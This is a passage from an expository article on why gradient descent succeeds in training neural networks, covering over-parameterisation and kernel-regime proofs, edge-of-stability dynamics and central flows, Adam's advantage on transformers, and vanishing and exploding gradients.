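This is the PL inequality with μ = λ and a lowest loss of zero. Suppose there are two examples whose output gradients have length 1 and inner product c. Then the eigenvalues of K are 1 + c and 1 − c. If the examples are almost identical, with c = 0.99, λ is only 0.01, and the network will be slow to learn different labels for them.

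In the two-weight network, K is the single number a² + b², which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no μ works for the whole plane. Xu and colleagues prove the same for two-layer linear networks in general. But gradient descent doesn't visit the whole plane, and Liu and colleagues show that the inequality only has to hold in a ball around the starting point, with a radius proportional to the initial error divided by μ. The steps shrink along with the loss, so their total length is finite and gradient descent reaches a global minimum without leaving the ball.

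We still have to show that K stays well-conditioned inside the ball, which depends on the network's width. In a network with m hidden nodes whose output is the sum of their contributions divided by √m, each entry of K starts as an average over m random nodes, so it is initially close to a fixed number. Training can change the output by about 1 by moving each node's weights by only about 1/√m, because m changes of size 1/√m × 1/√m add up to 1. That is 0.01 for 10,000 nodes and 0.001 for a million. Such small movements barely change the nodes' derivatives, so they barely change K.

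Liu and colleagues carry out this argument for networks of any depth with smooth nodes. ReLU nodes are harder to analyse because their derivative jumps. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved that both gradient descent and SGD reach a global minimum of the training loss for deep ReLU networks. They assumed only that no two training inputs are identical and that the network is wide enough. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of training, because the networks in the hardness proofs were small and fixed in advance.

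### How wide the proofs need networks to be

The first guarantees required enormous widths. The table gives the required number of nodes per layer as a power of the number of examples n, based on the comparison in Zou and Gu's *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The table omits factors for depth and for the distance between the two closest examples, which make the widths even larger.

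| ReLU network and method | Earlier bound | Zou and Gu |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, gradient descent | n¹⁴ | n⁸ |
| Deep, gradient descent | n²⁴ | n⁸ |
| Deep, SGD | n²⁴ | n¹⁷ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n²⁴ is about 6 × 10¹¹² and n⁸ is about 4 × 10³⁷. By comparison, the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its layers are about 12,000 nodes wide. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical networks, and attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU.

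The number of parameters may also be a better quantity than width to compare with n. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in realistic networks the number of parameters, not the width, is a large multiple of n. A single layer that connects 1,000 nodes to 1,000 others has a million weights, or 20 for each CIFAR-10 training image.

Stronger assumptions about the data reduce the required width to a realistic size. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) show in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* that the width need only grow as a power of log n. Their result covers classification with one hidden layer and assumes that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network separates the classes by a clear margin. True labels may meet this condition in cases where random labels would not.

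Chatterjee's result does not require the width to grow with n if the inputs are linearly independent. The CIFAR-10 training images cannot be, because there are 50,000 of them and each has only 3,072 numbers. A 2019 result by Kawaguchi and Huang is closer to practice, requiring a number of parameters that grows almost in proportion to n. *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) cites it in its review of earlier work.

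Aich and colleagues also tested the kernel explanation by measuring K while they trained small networks on a two-class version of MNIST. In most runs, the smallest eigenvalue stayed positive and the loss fell geometrically. With 1,024 nodes per layer and a step size of 0.001, however, the weights moved 1.870 from their starting point and the kernel's conditioning deteriorated. Halving the step size reduced the movement to 0.158 and restored the conditioning. A wide network can therefore leave the region that the theory covers if the steps are too long.

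They also estimated μ during training, but measured the remaining loss relative to the run's final loss. This estimate could be positive even if training were converging to a spurious minimum, so the eigenvalues of K are better evidence.

### Networks that learn features

The proofs work because the weights hardly move, which also makes the networks in them unlike real ones. A network whose kernel stays constant behaves like a linear model with fixed features. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) notes that in the infinite-width limit of this regime, the hidden nodes' activations don't change during training. Real networks learn features that suit the task, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that performance falls substantially when they can't.

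The fixed features severely limit what a network can learn, even when the target is simple. Safran and colleagues cite a proof that a network in the kernel regime can't learn a single ReLU node unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs. So a proof that covers only this regime can't fully explain why training works.

Several researchers have tried to prove convergence for networks whose features do change. One approach, called mean-field theory, treats the hidden nodes as particles and tracks their distribution. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) points out that these results require infinitely many nodes. Its own theorem covers networks of fixed, finite width, but it applies to a method that rescales the gradient using curvature information, not to plain gradient descent. Even at infinite width, earlier mean-field work left some cases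 open, including networks with several outputs, according to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026).

*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea to deep networks. It uses a scaling of the weights and step sizes called μP, which lets features keep changing during training no matter how wide the network is. The features end up far from their starting values, and training still converges to a global minimum. The theorem again applies only in the limit of infinite width.

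*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers finite networks, including transformers, the design behind current language models. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with an ordinary step size gets close to a stationary point. The step size depends on the depth and the narrowest layers, not on the largest width. Wang replaces the fixed μ with one that varies with the parameters and is positive except on a set of zero volume, so every stationary point outside that set is a global minimum.

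This last statement does not by itself rule out spurious minima. They could all lie inside the exceptional set and still attract gradient descent, as the spurious minimum of the quartic in the first section does.

### What extra width leaves in place

Extra width makes spurious minima rarer but doesn't always remove them. For any three or more different inputs, each a single number, there are labels that produce a spurious minimum in a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid nodes (whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1), however wide the layer is. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an older theorem, now known to be false, that such a network has no spurious minima if it has at least as many hidden nodes as training examples.

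An example with a single node shows where the old proof went wrong. Let the loss be

(1 − vφ(w))², with φ(w) = −(w − 1)²/8

At v = w = 1 the loss is 1. Nearby, v is positive and φ(w) is zero or negative, so the loss can't fall below 1 and the point is a local minimum. But this minimum is part of a plateau: if w stays at 1, v can move from 1 to −2 without changing the loss. From there, increasing w to 3 steadily lowers the loss to 0.

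Sun and colleagues report that every spurious minimum is of this kind if the last hidden layer has at least n nodes, the activations are continuous and the loss is convex in the network's output. The training loss then has no bad basins, which are enclosed regions that gradient descent would have to climb out of. With n − 1 nodes, some data sets produce a bad basin. This result needs a width of only n, far below n⁸, but it is weaker because the gradient on a plateau is zero, so gradient descent cannot find a way off it.

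The loss can also be non-convex near a global minimum. Safran and colleagues show that when the student and the teacher are the same size, the loss is strongly convex around every global minimum, with all Hessian eigenvalues at least 0.09. If the student has even one extra node, the loss isn't convex near any global minimum where it is differentiable, and the PL inequality fails there too.

To see why, suppose two student nodes, each with weights v/2, together reproduce one teacher node v. If their weights change to v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, where u is perpendicular to v, the output changes only for inputs near the boundary, as with the split node above. The share of inputs affected is proportional to ε, and so is the error on each of them. The loss averages the squared error, so it is proportional to ε³. The gradient averages the error itself, so its length is proportional to ε² and its squared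 length to ε⁴. Making ε ten times smaller divides the loss by 1,000 but the squared length of the gradient by 10,000, so no fixed μ can work.

This doesn't contradict the kernel proofs, which concern a finite training set. Safran and colleagues average the loss over all Gaussian inputs, which amounts to infinitely many equations, so no finite network has more parameters than equations. Points like these are also unusual. In most directions away from a global minimum, the loss still curves upwards. But the example shows that extra nodes can make a good minimum easier to reach while slowing the last part of the approach.

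### The shape of the set of solutions

When a network has more parameters (p) than equations to satisfy (n), the solutions typically form a continuous surface of dimension p − n rather than isolated points. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each of its 50,000 training images gives ten equations, or 500,000 in total. A network with 10 million parameters would therefore have a surface of solutions with 9.5 million dimensions.

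This surface is usually curved, so the loss can't be convex even very close to a solution, as Liu and colleagues point out. For the two-weight network, the solutions lie on the curve ab = 1. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both solutions, but at their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) the loss (ab − 1)² is about 0.32.

Separate training runs usually end at different solutions, and two groups of researchers, led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov, looked for paths between them. Sun and colleagues describe how Garipov's group trained a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, from three random starting points. On the flat plane through the three solutions, each one was at the bottom of its own basin, with higher loss in between. The group then connected two of the solutions, θ₁ and θ₂, by a curve with an adjustable point ψ:

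θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from the first solution to the second, bending towards ψ. Using SGD to choose the ψ that gave the lowest average loss along the curve produced a path of nearly constant loss. Draxler's group instead minimised the highest loss on the path and also found nearly level paths. The existence of such paths between solutions is called mode connectivity.

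The same method works on the two-weight network. With ψ = (0.75, 0.75), the curve from (2, ½) to (½, 2) passes through (1, 1), and the loss along it never exceeds 0.0003.

Mode connectivity suggests that the basins on the flat plane are parts of one large connected valley. It is weaker evidence about bad minima, because both ends of each path came from successful training runs, so the experiments provide little information about points that training didn't reach.

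### Rare dense clusters

Statistical physicists have found models in which simple algorithms succeed even though most solutions don't form anything like a connected valley. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, review work on the binary perceptron, a single threshold node whose N weights are each 1 or −1. It must classify αN random inputs with random labels. For large N, solutions almost always exist if α is below about 0.833 and almost never exist above it.

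A typical solution is isolated, in that the nearest other solution differs from it in a fixed fraction of all the weights. There are also exponentially many spurious local minima. The landscape resembles a golf course, with small holes far apart and nothing in the surrounding ground to show where they are, so local search should fail.

Algorithms succeed anyway because their search tends to lead them away from isolated solutions and towards rare dense clusters, in which each solution has exponentially many others close to it. Suppose a problem has 2¹⁰⁰ isolated solutions and one cluster of 2⁶⁰. A solution chosen at random has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being in the cluster, but a search that changes a few weights at a time is much more likely to reach the cluster than any isolated solution. Many local algorithms do end up in such clusters, where solutions also tend to generalise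 better.

The clusters appear to break up when α passes about 0.77. Physicists conjecture that the problem then has the overlap gap property, which means no two solutions are an intermediate distance apart. For example, every pair of solutions might differ in either fewer than 5 per cent of their weights or more than 30 per cent.

Such a gap makes any algorithm fail if its answer changes only slightly when one training example changes. If we replaced the examples one at a time until the whole data set was new, the algorithm's answer would have to move gradually to a distant solution, crossing the gap, where there are no solutions. With 10,000 weights, this would make learning hard between about 7,700 and 8,330 examples, even though exponentially many solutions exist.

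The binary perceptron is only an analogy for neural networks, because its weights are discrete and ordinary gradient descent can't train it. Zecchina and Perrupato also review a model closer to an over-parameterised network, with a random, fixed first layer and binary weights in the second. As this network grows with the number of examples fixed, exact solutions appear first, and dense clusters of solutions appear only at a larger size. That would explain why a network just big enough to fit its data can be hard to train while a bigger one is easy.

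### Models that cannot fit their data

Most of these results assume that the network can fit its training data exactly, and large language models can't. The same few words can have different continuations in different documents, so no setting of the parameters could predict all of them with certainty. GPT-3 was also trained on about 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments it predicts. Even if each token gave only one equation, there would be more equations than the model's 175 billion parameters. The tangent kernel then always has a zero eigenvalue, and the proof of the PL inequality above no longer works.

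Liu and colleagues propose a weaker condition for this case, which requires the PL inequality to hold only where the loss is above some threshold ε. Below ε, the landscape can have any shape and may contain spurious minima. If the condition holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, gradient descent reaches a loss below ε at the same linear rate as before.

If K has a zero eigenvalue, the inequality fails for some possible sets of labels, but it may still hold for the actual labels. The gradient can still be large compared with the loss if most of the error lies along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues. This could hold for most of a training run and fail only near the end, when the remaining error lies mostly along the other eigenvectors.

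Liu and colleagues conjecture that many large systems behave this way from the start of training until practitioners stop it. They don't test the conjecture on a language model or estimate ε for one. Wang's theorem covers transformers only if their width meets a certain condition. The explanation based on surplus parameters is therefore still a conjecture for language models.

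## Step size, curvature and where training ends

Most convergence proofs for neural networks require a step size small enough for the loss to fall at every step, as in the descent lemma. Practitioners usually choose a larger step size, and training still works.

The function f(x) = ½λx² shows why gradient descent should diverge when the curvature is too high for the step size. Its curvature is λ everywhere and its slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η replaces x with (1 − ηλ)x. Suppose η = 0.01. If λ is 100, x reaches the minimum in one step. If λ is 190, the multiplier is −0.9, so x crosses the minimum at every step but shrinks to about 0.5 per cent of its starting value after 50 steps. If λ is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large as at the start. The boundary between convergence and divergence is λ = 2/η, which is 200 here.

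On a quadratic function of many parameters, gradient descent solves a separate problem of this kind along each eigenvector of the Hessian. It diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines which step sizes are stable. Classical theory assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the sharpness while they trained networks with exact gradients instead of estimates from random batches. One network had two hidden layers of 200 nodes and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening.

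With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The loss began falling again, with many short rises, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

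With other step sizes, the sharpness also levelled off close to 2/η. In one run, cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps made the sharpness immediately start rising again until it levelled off at the new threshold, so the step size had been limiting it. The same thing happened in convolutional networks, deep linear networks and a transformer trained on text.

Keeping the sharpness below the threshold is possible but makes training very slow. In VGG, a 19-layer image network, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 when the steps were tiny. A stable step size would therefore have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

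Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wider networks, and in the infinite-width limit of the kernel regime, the Hessian barely changes. The kernel proofs in the previous section therefore describe networks in which progressive sharpening hardly occurs.

The threshold of 2/η is also exact only for full-batch training. Under SGD, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a particular value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower.

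### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A function of two variables is enough to show why training doesn't diverge:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − y

Its graph is a valley whose floor is the line x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the floor slopes down as y increases, so the walls get steeper as gradient descent moves along it. With η = 0.01, each step gives

x_new = (1 − 0.01y)x
y_new = y + 0.01(1 − ½x²)

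While x is tiny, y rises by 0.01 per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 200, x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows, by 3 per cent per step when y is 203. When |x| exceeds about 1.41, ½x² is greater than 1 and y starts to fall. Eventually y drops below 200, x shrinks again, and the cycle restarts.

If x is 0.0014 when y reaches 200, y climbs to about 204 over the next 400 or so steps. By then x is growing fast. It swings between roughly 6 and −6, which lowers y by up to 0.16 per step, and y falls to about 196. y falls much faster than it rose because the decrease depends on the square of x.

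The sharpness falls because the valley wall is lower where the valley is wider. For any fixed x other than zero, the loss ½yx² decreases as y decreases, so a gradient descent step from the wall moves partly back towards the wider part of the valley.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this happens for a large class of losses. Suppose that the weights alternate between two points at a distance x on either side of a centre w, along the sharpest direction. The parts of the two gradients that point across the valley cancel. Their average is approximately

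∇L(w) + ½x²∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness. The second term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation omits. It means that gradient descent also lowers the sharpness whenever it oscillates, and does so more strongly as the oscillation grows.

### Averaging out the oscillation

The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when several eigenvalues are at the threshold at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model only the smoothed path of the weights. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the smoothed path, which they call the central flow, follows

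dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Its value doesn't need to be measured. Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, σ² must be exactly large enough for the downward push of the oscillation to cancel progressive sharpening. In the valley above, the two pushes on y cancel when ½σ² = 1, so σ² = 2.

The central flow is equivalent to following the downhill direction after removing the part that would raise the sharpness. The remaining part still points downhill, so the loss along the central flow never rises. The loss of the actual weights is higher by about σ²/η, where σ² is the average square of their oscillation around the centre. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.0001, the oscillation adds 0.01 to the loss. The short rises in the loss come from changes in this added amount, while the loss at the centre keeps falling.

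Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with real training on six kinds of small network, including a transformer. In a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01, one eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and another at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout and correctly predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. Gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take, moved further and further from the weights.

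The predictions are less accurate with very large steps, large spikes in the loss, or nodes with a kink, such as ReLUs. They also tend to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared loss. All these tests used exact gradients and small datasets.

### What has been proved

The derivation of the central flow is informal. In the closest rigorous result, Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a version of itself constrained to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assume that progressive sharpening continues along the constrained path and that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, though real networks often have several there. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove for one simple function that training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

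Three papers from 2026 go further, although mostly without full proofs. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with steep walls and a level floor, and εh adds a slight slope along the floor. As ε approaches zero, gradient descent approaches the central flow, even with several eigenvalues at the threshold. The weights swing across the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. If ε = 0.0001, the last two take about 100 and 10,000 steps.

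Berthier's derivation doesn't bound the errors it leaves out, and he describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also has to assume that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption.

The model in *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) has three equations, for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The size grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. As a result, the sharpness settles at 2/η without Marion having to impose that threshold. Marion leaves open the precise conditions under which the model is valid.

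Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and a more detailed model from a single function of two successive weight settings, w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The stationary points of this function are the settings where gradient descent stops and the pairs of settings it alternates between forever. The same approach gives central flows for momentum methods and Adam, and these flows track real training on small networks.

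There is now a well-tested explanation of how gradient descent avoids diverging at the threshold, and a proof for a restricted case. No theorem yet shows that a real network must meet the proof's assumptions, and none covers training with random batches.

### Measurements on language models

Measuring the sharpness directly can take hundreds of products of the Hessian with a vector, and some of the fast software for training language models can't compute them. Most studies have therefore stopped at about 10 million parameters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that needs less computation, called "critical sharpness". It is 2 divided by the smallest step size that would raise the loss in the direction the optimiser is about to move. If that step size is 0.004, the critical sharpness is 500. Finding it by doubling or halving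 a trial step and then narrowing the range usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

For gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient along its eigenvector. It can't exceed the true sharpness but can be far lower. If half the squared gradient lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 200 and half along one with eigenvalue 0, critical sharpness is 100.

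Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell early in training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and a second stage of 50 billion tokens. This shows progressive sharpening in a large model, but it does not show that the model's curvature was at the threshold.

The evidence for the threshold itself comes from separate runs with GPT-style transformers and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For Adam, the relevant sharpness is measured after rescaling each parameter by Adam's step size for it. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold for this rescaled sharpness is about 38/η. In these runs, the rescaled sharpness fell as the step size increased at the start, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and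 rose when the step size decreased at the end.

Kaiyue Wen and colleagues describe pretraining as movement along a river at the bottom of a steep valley. They use this picture to explain a common schedule in which the step size stays constant for most of the run and then drops sharply. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and quickly during the drop. In their account, large steps carry the weights along the river but also keep them bouncing up the valley walls, and the loss doesn't show much of the progress until the steps get smaller.

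Noise from random batches can keep the weights on the valley walls even when the sharpness is well below its threshold. Suppose the gradient of ½λx² has noise of variance s² at each step. Then x never settles, and if the step size η is small enough that ηλ is small, the average loss is about ηs²/4. Cutting the step size to a tenth removes about nine tenths of this extra loss, even if the weights move no further along the valley floor.

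### Why transformers need Adam

Plain gradient descent usually trains transformers far more slowly than Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter by −ηm/√v. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, Adam moves both by η per step, while gradient descent would move the first a thousand times as far as the second.

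Adam's advantage over SGD grows as batches get larger and the gradients get less noisy, according to work by Frederik Kunstner and colleagues that Cohen, Damian and colleagues cite. This is evidence against the idea that Adam does better because it copes better with noise. Two other explanations have more support.

Kunstner and colleagues attribute much of Adam's advantage over gradient descent to rare words. Suppose each word has its own parameter and a given word makes up a fraction p of the text. The word's share of the average loss, and so its parameter's gradient, is proportional to p. Gradient descent would therefore need about 50,000 times as many steps to learn a word that appears once in a million words as one that appears once in twenty. Adam divides the gradient by √v, which is also proportional to p, so p cancels.

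Rare words matter little individually, but together they make up a large part of any text. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent reduced the loss on frequent words much faster than on rare ones, while Adam reduced both at more similar rates. They reproduced the gap in image networks and even linear models by training them on data with a few common classes and many rare ones, so it doesn't depend on the transformer design.

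The other explanation is uneven curvature. If a loss has curvature 1,000 along one parameter and 1 along another, gradient descent needs a step size below 0.002. The second parameter then shrinks by at most 0.2 per cent per step, and reducing it a thousandfold takes about 3,450 steps. With separate step sizes of 0.001 and 1, both parameters would reach the minimum in one step.

Separate step sizes for each parameter help only if the steep and flat directions of the loss line up with the parameter axes. A Hessian with entries of 500.5 on the diagonal and 499.5 off the diagonal has eigenvalues of 1,000 and 1, but its steep and flat directions are equal mixtures of the two parameters. Neither parameter should have a larger step, so Adam's rescaling has no advantage.

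Yushun Zhang and colleagues found that the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature, vary greatly between the blocks of parameters in a transformer, such as those for attention and for word embeddings, but much less between the layers of a convolutional network. SGD did about as well as Adam on problems where the blocks had similar eigenvalues, and worse where they differed. The same contrast appeared on quadratic functions they constructed with and without such differences, so it is more than a correlation across architectures.

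These explanations overlap. In the one-parameter-per-word example, a rare word's curvature is also proportional to p, so rare words are one source of uneven curvature. They are unlikely to be the only source, because transformers often train better with Adam even when they classify photographs from equally common classes.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues used their central-flow analysis to study RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. At the edge of stability, RMSProp's oscillations change v, which adjusts the step sizes until they reach the limit of stability. If η is large, these step sizes have the highest harmonic mean that stability allows. For the Hessian with 1,000 and 1 on its diagonal, they would be 0.002 and 2.

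Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that in small networks, RMSProp's step sizes usually reduced the loss faster than the largest stable single step size, though there were exceptions, especially when η was small. The oscillations also steered RMSProp towards regions of lower curvature, where it could take larger steps. When the researchers removed this effect from the flow, the path entered sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly.

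### Where training stops

If training ended at a stationary point, the gradient would shrink towards zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked this in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021) by estimating the gradient over the whole training set, not just one batch. They trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, on ImageNet with the usual schedule, which divides the step size by ten every 30 passes through the data. Within each period of constant step size, the loss levelled off but the gradient's length stayed roughly the same.

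Longer training didn't change this. With a constant step size of 0.01, the loss stopped clearly improving after about 50 passes, and the gradient still had not shrunk after 300. Smaller step sizes gave larger gradients. The kinks in ReLU nodes can't be the reason either, because Transformer-XL, a language model with a differentiable loss, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, which a network can fit exactly, the gradient did go to zero.

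Oscillation explains how the gradient can be large while the loss stays steady. If the curvature across the valley is 200 and the weights are 0.01 from the floor, the gradient has a length of 2, but moving to the floor would reduce the loss by only 0.01. In Cohen, Damian and colleagues' experiments, the squared gradient was much smaller along the central flow than at the actual weights, so most of the squared gradient at the weights came from the component across the valley.

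Gradient descent can't normally settle at a stationary point with a sharpness above 2/η. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) suggests that networks may lack sufficiently flat stationary points near the path that training takes.

A language model's gradient can grow late in training. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and the length of its gradient more than doubled towards the end. He attributes this to an interaction between the step-size schedule, weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step) and normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside the network).

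Because of the rescaling, multiplying the weights just before a normalisation layer by a constant doesn't change the loss. Their gradient is therefore perpendicular to them, and each gradient step makes them longer while weight decay makes them shorter. For SGD, the two effects balance when

‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2d/η)

where g is the gradient for that layer, w its weights and d the strength of the weight decay. Cutting η to a hundredth would raise this ratio tenfold. The actual increase is smaller, since small steps also slow the approach to the new balance. When Defazio reduced the weight decay in proportion to the step size, most of the increase disappeared and the loss was lower.

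Defazio's gradients come from single batches and are mostly noise, so they are weaker evidence that the full gradient stays large than Zhang and colleagues' measurements. But they show that a growing gradient doesn't necessarily mean training is failing. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the same result to argue that gradient size is a poor measure of success.

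Even the centre of the oscillation is not necessarily near a local minimum. The valley walls curve upwards, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that the Hessian generally has negative eigenvalues as well, so the loss curves downwards in other directions. Gradient descent can therefore find weights with a low training loss that are not at a local minimum.

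## Gradients through long computations, from trainable designs to chaos

Gradient descent needs a gradient of usable size, and a long computation doesn't automatically provide one. Suppose a program updates a state s over T steps, with s_t = f(s_{t−1}, w). By the chain rule, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is

∂s_T/∂s_0 = J_T J_{T−1} … J_1

where J_t, the Jacobian of step t, is the matrix of derivatives of s_t with respect to s_{t−1}. The gradient with respect to w is a sum with one term per step, and each term contains the part of this product from that step to the end. In a deep network the steps are layers. In a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, they are repeated uses of the same weights.

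If the state is a single number, each Jacobian is also a number, called the gain. With a gain of 0.9, 100 steps multiply the signal by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With a gain of 1.1, they multiply it by about 14,000. These problems are called vanishing and exploding gradients. A larger learning rate doesn't fix vanishing gradients, because the gradient's terms shrink unequally. With a gain of 0.9, the first of 100 steps contributes over 30,000 times less to the gradient than the last, so it barely affects the update.

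### Designs that keep the gain near one

The chain of ten weights in an earlier section had a vanishing gradient. With every weight at 0.1, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is the product of the other nine, or 10⁻⁹, so gradient descent needed about 60 million steps. Starting every weight near 1 would avoid the problem.

Scaled initialisation does the same for wide layers. Suppose a layer has n inputs of typical size 1 and random weights with mean zero and variance v. Each weighted sum then has a mean square of nv, and a ReLU node halves this by setting negative values to zero. Choosing v = 2/n therefore keeps the signal the same size from layer to layer, and a similar calculation applies to the gradient in the backward pass. For n = 1,000, the weights need a standard deviation of about 0.045. At 0.05, the signal would grow by about 12 per cent per layer, or 70,000-fold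 over 100 layers.

Initialisation controls the gain only at the start of training. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that even recurrent networks that start close to the identity drift away from it as their weights change, and their gradients eventually vanish or explode. Normalisation layers keep correcting the scale during training. They divide the signal by its typical size, so larger weights before such a layer don't raise the combined gain.

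A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block computes x + F(x) and has a gain of 1 + F′(x). If F′ is 0.01 in each of 100 blocks, the product of their gains is about 2.7. Without the added input, it would be 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Recurrent networks can use gates for the same purpose. The LSTM, a design from 1997, has a memory c that changes at each step to fc + iu, where u is new content. The network computes the gates f and i, which are both between 0 and 1. The gain along the memory is f per step. If f is 0.99, about 37 per cent of the signal remains after 100 steps, and because f can't exceed 1, the signal along this path can't explode.

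Linear state-space models, a newer kind of sequence model, are even stricter. Each step multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds an input, so the Jacobian is A whatever the input. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) explains that keeping the magnitudes of A's eigenvalues near 1 is then enough to control the gradient.

### Experiments that remove them

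In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 30-layer ReLU network trained successfully with v = 2/n but learned nothing with v = 1/n, which shrinks the signal by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 in total.

Removing normalisation can have a milder effect. In 2018 Johan Bjorck and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 without it. With a step size of 0.0001, the network still trained and was about as accurate as a normalised network at that step size. At 0.003 and 0.1 it diverged, while the normalised network trained and became more accurate than it had been at 0.0001. In this case, normalisation helped mainly by allowing larger steps.

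He's group also tested the residual connection by halving the direct path in all 54 blocks of a 110-layer network, so that each block computed x/2 + F(x). The direct path alone then had a gain of 2⁻⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.6 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

A much larger experiment used language models with 27 billion parameters. In a design called hyper-connections, several parallel paths replace the single residual path, and the network learns matrices that mix them at every layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) found that with four paths, the product of these matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times. Around step 12,000, the loss jumped and the gradient became unstable. A gain of only 1.1 per layer would compound to 3,000 over 84 layers.

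Xie and colleagues then required the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix only redistributes the signal. For example, a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns signals of 1 and 3 into 1.6 and 2.4, which still add up to 4. Products of such matrices have the same property. The largest gain fell to about 1.6 (not exactly 1, because the software enforces the constraint only approximately), and the jump in the loss disappeared. The new design adds 6.7 per cent to training time. The language model *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version of it.

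Although the unconstrained model was unstable, it finished training and beat an ordinary residual network on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report.

Gradient size can't be the whole reason these designs help, either. In another 2015 experiment, He and colleagues found that, without residual connections, a 34-layer network had higher training error than an 18-layer one, even though normalisation kept the deeper network's gradients at a healthy size.

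### The selection argument

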